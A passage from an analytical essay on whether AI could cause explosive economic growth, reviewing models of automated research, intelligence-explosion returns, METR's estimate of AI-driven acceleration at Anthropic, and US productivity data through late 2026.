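The causes of delay are a better guide. High-pressure steam needed better boilers, and people had to work out how to organise factories and offices around motors and computers. Much of this was the kind of design work that AI may increasingly do. AI would do less to overcome the other main obstacle, which is that owners keep old factories that still run well enough. They will replace a factory early only if the new one is so much better that it pays to scrap a working building.

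In all four episodes, people also did nearly all the inventing. Someone had to think of each new use for an engine, a motor or a computer and make it work, and the number of people who could do this grew slowly. The automation rate of 1.7 percent a year measures what human inventors achieved with the help of machines, so it may be a poor guide to what happens once machines can do the inventing.

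## Automating research: can faster ideas remove the bottlenecks?

The strongest reply to the weak-link argument is that AI could invent machines to do the tasks that still need people. If AI systems could design a robot that rewires old buildings, electricians would no longer be scarce, and the same systems could then work on the next bottleneck. But research has its own weak links, and inventions get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

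### How research turns into growth

Economists describe discovery with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to the amount of research. Tadepalli uses the standard form:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because research teams sometimes duplicate each other's work. A positive β means progress gets harder as technology advances. If λ and β both equal 1, doubling the level of technology halves its growth rate unless research doubles too.

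*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that new ideas take increasing research effort. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper reports the same pattern in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. Steady growth has therefore depended on a growing research workforce, which cannot grow faster than the population forever.

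AI could change this because better technology would itself supply more research. Suppose R rises in proportion to A^m. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λm − β). If λm is greater than β, each doubling of technology adds more research than the next doubling needs, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If λm is less than β, progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. The ratio λm/β is known as the returns to research, and growth accelerates when it is above 1.

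### Weak links in research

Benjamin Jones, who argues that automation always creates new bottlenecks, published a model of AI in research in 2025. In it, research output is a harmonic mean of productivity across tasks, an average that the slowest tasks dominate. If AI does a fraction a of the tasks and is b times as productive at them as people, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/b)

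If AI does half of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. If AI does 90 percent of the work but only twice as fast, the project also takes 10 + 45 = 55 days. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. Increasing only AI's share of the work or only its speed has a limited effect. An infinitely fast AI that does half the work can only double the pace, and so can an AI that does all the work twice as fast.

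The formula matches the weak-link economy with σ at 0.5 if nobody changes tasks. Infinitely productive AI at half the tasks would then double output, or quadruple it if the researchers freed by AI moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them. Some of that extra gain is realistic, since a scientist who no longer writes code can spend the time planning experiments.

### Software that improves itself

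Jones's formula gives the speed-up from a particular level of AI. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating by itself if AI companies had a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli objects to the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

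Both have to improve fast enough. Better efficiency alone gives a company more and more AI labour for the same tasks, until the tasks left to people hold everything up. Better capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, without adding to the supply of AI researchers. Tadepalli measures each kind of progress against the growth of human research staff:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / staff growth

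capability returns = k × software's share × horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × staff growth)

Here k is the tail index, and software's share is the part of the growth in task horizons that did not come from more training compute. Tadepalli puts that share at 46 percent. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

In his baseline, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Capability returns are much higher, at 3.45 with σ at 0.61, so each doubling of cumulative research would raise the limit that human tasks place on research output about 11-fold.

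An explosion with returns of 1.07 would develop slowly, because each doubling of cumulative research would raise the pace of progress by only 5 percent. Technology in the model would become infinite after about 17 years if progress started at its recent pace, efficiency were the only limit and researchers never duplicated each other's work. With returns of 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's 95 percent interval, this would take about nine months. These times are not forecasts, but they show that how far returns exceed the threshold matters more than whether they cross it.

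### Why 49 percent is not a probability

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against treating the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to span the published evidence, and different ranges would change the result. The data are also noisy and come from past AI development, when human researchers did most of the work. Still, the result shows that the published evidence is not enough to settle the question.

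Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli prefers to estimate this growth from the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After allowing for better hardware, that fall implies that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. At the other extreme, one study retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computing. If that is right, progress could slow sharply once the chip supply stopped growing.

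Capability returns are less certain to stay above 1 than Tadepalli's simulations suggest. They fall below 1 if k is less than about 0.38, and the hours in OpenAI's GDPval tasks imply a k of 0.34. The simulations don't cover this case because the lowest k they use is 0.52.

A more serious omission is the computing power that AI companies use for experiments, since Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and with a fixed supply they would have to take turns. Past efficiency gains also came while companies were running increasingly large experiments, but his calculation compares those gains with staff growth alone. If the experiments contributed much, the true returns are lower than 1.07. Better judgement about which experiments to run would work in the other direction. Tadepalli's model treats superhuman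 judgement only as an efficiency gain and leaves out the possibility of it driving an explosion by itself.

Other estimates of the returns to software research are mostly somewhat higher, ranging from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also found that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. They asked what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research, which Tadepalli's model cannot cover because it always leaves some tasks to people.

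### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

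METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI explains about 80 percent of it, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. In Jones's formula, a company would get that speed-up from AI that does half the research ten times as fast, or 90 percent of it twice as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

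The estimate depends heavily on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its competitors tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work. Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

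By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements may be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a large part of the research and still only keep progress at its old pace, much as a series of great inventions may have kept US growth at 2 percent. The October report is probably stronger evidence about speed, because DeepMind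 assessed speed directly, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

Even a reliable finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled would not show that an explosion has begun, because one year of faster progress could be either a one-time increase or the start of a compounding process. If AI keeps doing the same share of the research equally well, the pace rises once and stays there. An explosion requires further speed-ups, each caused by the progress before it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation.

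Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, believes the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a related early-warning threshold.

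### Experiments, trials and construction

Software research is unusually easy to speed up. An AI system can write a program, run it and read the result within minutes, and a successful change can be copied immediately. Most other research has to wait for physical processes. Cells take time to grow, and a trial testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to last long enough for some patients to have them.

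Suppose a new drug takes three years of design and laboratory analysis, followed by seven years of trials. If AI did the first part instantly, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of ten. That is only about 1.4 times as fast, however capable the AI is.

AI can considerably raise the output of slow research, such as drug development, without making any single experiment faster. If one in ten drug candidates passes its trials and AI chooses candidates twice as likely to pass, the same trials will produce twice as many drugs. AI could also design more candidates to test at once, or simulate an experiment well enough that nobody has to run it. More simultaneous trials would still need more patients, doctors and laboratories, so some of the bottleneck would move from ideas to people and equipment.

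Waiting times matter much more when discoveries feed back into research. If each round of improvements raises research output by half and takes a month, output grows 130-fold in a year. If each round instead requires a new chip factory and takes two years, output grows by 22 percent a year. AI could shorten construction by designing simpler factories or directing robots to build them, but those robots would first have to exist in large numbers.

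### Feedback between fields of research

Better software also helps fields other than software research. AI can help design chips, and better chips let a company run more AI researchers. If returns in software and chip design are each below 1, neither field can sustain acceleration alone, but the two together might.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of research is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. The number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of research produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.8 doublings of chip performance. Progress in either field alone would slow down, but together they add 1.6 doublings of research capacity for each doubling of research, so progress accelerates.

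Actual returns in chip research have been far higher than 0.8. In Bloom and his colleagues' data, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. That gives returns of about five, even though each new doubling of density took more researchers than the last. This figure probably somewhat overstates what the researchers contributed, because chipmakers were also building more expensive factories throughout the period.

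*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such links between fields with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. Output in the model then heads towards infinity at a definite date within six years, a result called a singularity. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until some limit outside the model stops it.

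World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model with the same kinds of loop. In the model, whether growth explodes depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in fields such as AI software and computer hardware, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. If AI automated every sector equally, automating 13 percent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth.

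The high returns in chip research help explain why the threshold is so low. If σ is 1 and AI does a sixth of the research tasks, doubling the supply of AI research raises total research by a sixth of a doubling. The combined returns to chip and software research are about six, so this increase is just enough to double the supply of AI research again. The feedback loop through output and investment lowers the threshold further.

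This reasoning fails if research tasks are weak links (σ below 1) and AI is limited to a fixed 13 percent of them. The remaining 87 percent would soon hold research back, and better AI would add almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues instead let automation continue, and find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The argument from automated research therefore gives a reason to expect machines to take over the remaining tasks at a rising pace, though it does not settle the disagreement about how fast that will be.

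The six-year result also depends on software gains reaching other fields quickly. A chip factory takes about two years to build, so a loop that depended on new factories could run only three times in that period. Most of the early acceleration would have to come from software, better chips made in existing factories, or research that does not need new buildings. The assessments of Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover only AI development, so they provide no evidence of how fast software gains would spread to other fields.

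## Simulated growth: how fast the remaining human work must shrink

When σ is 0.3, a relation in Jones and Tonetti's model implies that output per person would grow by 30 percent a year if machines took over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. That rate of automation is about twelve times the historical rate of 1.7 percent.

### The automation rate each growth rate needs

The relation holds when capital's share of income is steady. Leaving aside other sources of TFP growth, it is

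growth in output per person = people's improvement + x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the automation rate, and people's improvement is how fast they get better at their own tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. The last term combines x, from freed workers moving to the remaining tasks, and xσ/(1 − σ), from automated tasks no longer holding production back.

The table gives values of x calculated from the model's relation, using continuous rates. Jones and Tonetti do not report these values.

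| Growth in output per person | Automation rate needed, σ = 0.3 | Time for human tasks to halve | Automation rate needed, σ = 0.6 | Time for human tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 66 years | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 5% | 3% | 22 years | 2% | 39 years |
| 10% | 7% | 10 years | 4% | 18 years |
| 30% | 21% | 3.4 years | 12% | 5.9 years |

With σ at 0.3, 5 percent growth requires slightly less than twice the historical automation rate. With σ at 0.6, the historical rate alone would give nearly 5 percent.

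Even with σ at 0.3, the relation gives 2.9 percent for the historical rate, more than the US economy achieved. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, other sources of TFP subtracted about 0.6 percentage points a year.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In the full model, the automation rate depends on research. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, which adds to a single stock of ideas. New ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better at theirs. Firms give a task to machines once that becomes cheaper than paying people. This raises output, and the extra output pays for more research.

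This loop slows down because production needs every task (σ = 0.3) and because ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two speeds of machine improvement. In the first run, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, their estimate for private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points faster, as they did in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017.

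The March 2026 version of the paper (version 0.4) describes both runs in full. Slides Jones presented in May contain newer figures. Both runs start in 2020, and the trend is what income would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

| Result | March paper | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Historical pattern: growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Historical pattern: income in 2060, compared with trend | 13% higher | 15% higher |
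| Computer-industry pattern: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer-industry pattern: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computer-industry pattern: income in 2050, compared with trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

If AI continues the historical pattern, it adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth over 40 years. Some of that gain doesn't come from automation, because Jones and Tonetti let the 0.6-point drag from other sources of TFP fade slowly to zero. The fade would eventually raise growth by more than the half-point that growth gains in this simulation by 2075.

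Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's argument in its title. The title fits the historical run, but in the computer-industry run growth reaches 6 percent after about ten years and roughly 10 percent after twenty, and incomes explode after a little under forty. Machines across the economy have not improved like computers since 2020, so these figures are best read as years from whenever such improvement begins.

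### Three endings

ChatGPT's estimates of past automation say nothing about how hard the last tasks will be for machines, so Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities:

- Machines eventually do every task. All income then goes to capital, and growth explodes.
- About 3 percent of tasks always need people. Machines become so plentiful that nearly all income goes to labour, and growth ends up at 0.5 percent.
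- The share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Capital's share of income settles at a little over a third. This is the baseline, and growth in it can either explode or level off.

In the historical run, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so nobody could tell from this century's growth figures whether the economy was heading for an explosion or for near-stagnation. In the computer-industry run, the paths separate within a few decades, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

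### What decides whether the baseline explodes

The outcome in the baseline depends on Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of increasing returns. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x₀ / (1 − σ)) / growth in total output

where x₀ is the automation rate at the start. The numerator is the growth in output per person from the earlier relation. The denominator is about 3 percent, and because research gets a constant share of output, it is also the growth rate of research spending. Φ therefore compares the growth that research produces with the growth in research needed to produce it. Above 1, each round of the loop is stronger than the last, and growth explodes.

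Φ is 0.95 in the historical run and 2.06 in the computer-industry run. At 0.95, growth levels off at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 percent a year, that is 19 percent, though the economy approaches it extremely slowly. With population growth of 0.25 percent, the default in Epoch AI's GATE model, it would be just under 5 percent.

The historical run is so close to the threshold that small changes decide the outcome. Under the approximate formula, Φ reaches 1 at an initial automation rate of 1.75 percent, and ChatGPT's estimate is 1.7 percent. If the true rate was half that, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth only 1.3 percent. The outcome also depends on capital's long-run share, which Jones and Tonetti set at 36 percent, although their formula gives 41 percent with the inputs they print. With a 41 percent share, Φ would be 1.14 and growth would explode.

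In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti reported increasing returns above the threshold for explosive growth and forecast that incomes in 2060 would be 19 percent above trend. By the March version, the long-run forecast had changed completely, but the forecast for 2060 had moved by only six percentage points. The model is far more informative about the next few decades than about what follows them.

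Φ would also rise if AI made research easier. Coey suggests AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that ideas would not get harder to find as quickly. If each doubling of ideas required four times as much research instead of eight, Φ in the historical run would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. He also expects AI to direct research effort better, which would raise λ, the model's exponent on research effort. But Jones and Tonetti already set λ at 1, its usual maximum.

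Even when Φ is above 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, because automation at first takes over only 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. At that rate the remaining tasks halve every 17 years, and the relation gives growth of about 6 percent. Automation has to become five times as fast before growth reaches 30 percent.

### Models with faster growth

McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest run. He attributes nearly all of the difference to when general-purpose robots arrive. He expects them in about 2030, but infers from Jones's slower run an arrival in the 2040s or later. His 2030 date depends on METR's trend also holding for physical tasks.

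*GATE*'s important assumption is that a finite amount of training compute is enough for AI to do every task in the economy. Once AI begins to have a significant effect, each tenfold increase in compute, counting better algorithms, automates the same additional share of tasks. So if compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the share of tasks left to people falls linearly to zero. The 1/T law produced the same pattern for working hours.

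Automating tasks at a constant pace is enough for explosive growth, because x is a fraction of the tasks that remain. Ten years before full automation, machines take over a tenth of the remaining tasks in a year. Five years before, they take over a fifth. With GATE's σ of about 0.6, the relation gives growth of about 25 percent ten years before full automation and 50 percent five years before. This assumes that AI workers are plentiful and the rest of the capital stock keeps up. GATE makes rapid investment expensive, so growth in the model itself would be slower.

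GATE is conservative in other respects. It holds TFP constant, so AI does not speed up research in medicine, materials or anything else outside computing. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make the model's estimates too low. It also notes that in models of this kind growth often levels off after full automation, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model full automation leads to infinite income.

GATE's users can change how much compute full automation requires, but the simulation always reaches full automation, even under an optional setting that makes investors unsure whether it will. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that some work is never automated, which matters most to economists who expect bottlenecks.

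The compute requirement may also be hard to meet. Epoch AI cites a median estimate that training AI to do everything would take 10³⁶ operations. It also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Better algorithms would help, but GATE by default caps their improvement after 2025 at 10,000-fold, which raises the higher limit only to the equivalent of 10³⁵. Larger training runs alone might therefore not be enough.

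The central question in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is whether human work has a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks of varying complexity, and machines take over increasingly complex ones. If the tail of ever more complex tasks is thick enough, people always have enough to do, and wages may rise forever. But wages collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it.

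Task length is only a rough substitute for complexity, but it shows how the tail of the task distribution affects growth. With a Pareto tail, a steady doubling time produces a constant automation rate and therefore constant growth. If the longest task has a fixed length, the automation rate keeps rising until no tasks are left for people.

Growth can be fast even if harder tasks never run out. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and firms use each advance at once, growth stays at 2.5 percent only if each doubling covers about half a percent of the remaining work. If each doubling covers 7 percent, growth is 30 percent. The lowest share from the task-length data was 8 percent per doubling.

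In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether growth would become about ten times as fast if AI could replace people in most work. The first of the three mechanisms they identify is a feedback loop between population and ideas. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, but AI workers could restore it.

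The second mechanism is that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, at a rate that depends on what the machines produce relative to their cost. Suppose machines do everything, and the economy invests 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Growth reaches 30 percent a year only if each dollar of capital produces $1.75 of output a year. In the model's starting economy, it produces 40 cents. If people invested 60 percent of output, 58 cents would be enough.

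The third is a large one-time gain from automating many tasks in a short period. At σ = 0.3, halving the tasks left to people adds 5 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 20 years, and 33 points if it takes three.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people intend, and slow automation, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation remain uncertain. Their conclusion depends largely on their starting assumption that AI can replace people in most jobs, which already removes the bottleneck that slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's model.

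### The growth that task horizons imply

The relation can also be used to calculate growth from an automation rate. The next table starts with the rates from the task-length data and then relaxes one assumption at a time. The third row uses the pace at which AI improved in the text-based tests by Mertens and colleagues. All growth figures use σ = 0.3.

| Assumption | Human tasks automated in the first year | Growth in output per person that year |
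|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail in hours, k = 1.31, used at once | 92% | 37-fold |
| 1/T law in hours, from an 8-hour horizon, used at once | 35% | 86% |
| Pace of the text-based tests, in all work | 25% | 52% |
| The same pace, but only in work people can do remotely | 9% | 15% |
| The same, and freed workers stay idle | 9% | 4.5% |
| AI can do everything now, but firms take 30 years to hand over half | 2.3% | 3.9% |
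| Historical automation rate | 1.7% | 3.0% |

No economy will grow 37-fold in a year, so at least one assumption behind the first row is wrong. A low σ cannot explain why growth would be slower, because even if σ were zero, growth would be at least as fast as the automation rate. Freed workers would still move to the remaining tasks. In the fourth row, setting σ to zero would lower growth only from 15 percent to 10 percent. Weak links therefore hold growth down only when automation is slow or workers cannot move.

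Restricting AI to remote work, about 35 percent of tasks by the estimate Ho cites, slows growth much more and makes the boost temporary. Growth would fall from 15 percent in the first year to 6 percent in the fifth and 2 percent in the tenth, as AI ran out of remote work to take over. Output per person would still rise by 86 percent over the decade, compared with 22 percent at the usual rate.

If the freed workers do not move to other tasks, growth in the first year falls to 4.5 percent. GATE's default setting lets people switch tasks instantly, which Epoch AI calls relatively aggressive. The alternative never lets them switch, which Epoch AI calls extremely conservative. Actual worker mobility is somewhere between the two, and probably closer to no switching in the first few years, before people have had time to retrain.

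A shortage of machines would have a similar effect. The relation assumes that capital's share of income is steady, which requires machines to multiply or improve fast enough to do the newly automated work. If automation outpaced these gains and capital's share rose from 36 to 60 percent, output would be 18 percent lower than the relation predicts. Korinek and Suh find that wages can fall in this situation even before full automation, because automation makes workers abundant while capital is still scarce.

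If firms hand work over to AI slowly, growth can stay near its usual rate even if AI can do everything. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. If firms handed over all human work at that pace, growth would be 3.9 percent. The comparison is loose. The handover could be slower because reorganising a firm is much harder than buying a lamp, or faster because AI needs no new wiring.

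Suppose that AI keeps learning remote work at the pace of the text-based tests, freed workers find other jobs and machines are plentiful. Growth then stays at 2.5 percent only if firms hand AI about 15 percent of the work that comes within its reach in the first year. The rest accumulates, so after five years at the same automation rate, AI would be able to do 27 percent of the tasks people do today, but firms would have handed over about 7 percent.

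## What output and productivity figures show by late 2026

US labour productivity rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than its average since 1947. Most of that year's figures look ordinary, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put third-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. GDP grew at a rate of 4.3 percent that quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

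### Productivity before and after 2023

An annual rate is how much productivity would grow if a quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Productivity actually rose by 1.2 percent between the second and third quarters, half of the year's gain. In the winter it had been growing at an annual rate of only about 1.3 percent. Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that productivity is volatile from quarter to quarter, so the longer averages are a better guide.

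| Period | Productivity growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% | 14 years |

Whether recent productivity growth needs explaining depends on the baseline. Productivity is now about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the unusually weak pace of 2007 to 2019, but less than 1 percent higher than it would have been at the pace since 1947.

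Much of the improvement also came too early for AI to have caused it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

Revisions are another problem. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6 percent, and BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a lower figure for the year as well. In March 2026 BLS cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. This revision and one new quarter of data lifted average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, a change at least as large as several forecasts of AI's entire contribution.

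### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP when companies spend money on data centres and when people use AI to produce more. Only the second is a productivity gain from AI, but the first is much easier to see. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision of third-quarter GDP to the AI buildout, investment in software and consumer spending.

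Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects average spending of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the American canal, railway or electrification booms took.

Most of this spending adds nothing to US output, because the equipment comes from abroad. If a company imports a server for $300,000, investment and imports both rise by $300,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP does not change.

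Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75 percent of it went on imports. In the simulation, data centres raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The stock-market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

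These are effects on the level of GDP, accumulated since mid-2024. Spread over a little more than two years, the larger one adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Data-centre investment also stops adding to growth soon after its share of GDP levels off. Furman estimates that even if this investment grows by a further half a percent of GDP every year, it will have raised GDP by only 0.7 percent by the end of 2028.

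Because the economy was already near full employment, the Federal Reserve in the simulation raises interest rates when AI companies spend more, and other investment falls, which offsets part of the boost to growth. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres has dropped from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, though AI may not be the only reason. If the boom ended, losing both the data-centre spending and the stock-market gains would take only about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, according to the same model.

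Furman leaves out what the new data centres help people produce. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Two readings of the pickup

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the US government's finances, added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, provides some support for this. In its main model, AI raises productivity and lets industries use fewer inputs. The results were less robust when the researchers changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

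In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Philip Luck offers a different explanation. Luck, who directs CSIS's economics programme, thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. They have since let their workforces shrink relative to output, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

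By his figures, productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, but hours worked grew much more slowly in the second. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year.

That comparison can't separate the two readings. If AI replaced workers and demand did not rise, output would also stay on its old path while hours fell. The 1990s may be the wrong model, because a computer boom that makes firms expand affects the figures differently from an AI boom that lets them hire less.

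Luck's comparison of industries is more informative. If AI caused the pickup, the industries most exposed to it should have cut hours most. He tried six measures of exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries made the largest cuts. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict its cuts, even after he allowed for AI exposure. Productivity also did not accelerate more in the exposed industries.

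However, his industry productivity figures end in 2024, when the best AI systems could complete only short tasks and few firms used them. The comparison is good evidence that AI did not start the pickup, but it provides little evidence about whether AI has helped sustain it since.

Luck also cites a measure of TFP from the San Francisco Fed that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It rose by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5 percent. Some of the gap reflects new equipment, which raises labour productivity but not TFP. But that is very low even for TFP growth, which has averaged 0.9 percent since 1987. One year is a short period for such a noisy series, but it shows no sign of a boom.

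His explanation becomes less plausible over time, because a firm can shed its surplus workers only once. If productivity is still growing by 2.4 percent a year in 2028, the reason will not be that firms are shedding workers they kept on in 2021. The latest figures don't fit either side's account well. Hours rose by 0.2 percent over the year, so firms as a group were no longer cutting them. Output rose by 2.6 percent, which is no faster than its average since late 2019.

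Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, even though GDP grew fast. Mutikani suggests that the surge in productivity could explain this. A shortage of workers could also have caused the surge, by forcing firms to produce more with the workers they had.

Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect the share to fall if machines were taking over tasks quickly, but it also falls whenever pay lags behind a burst of productivity, whatever its cause, and hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent over the year after inflation.

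### How much AI could be adding

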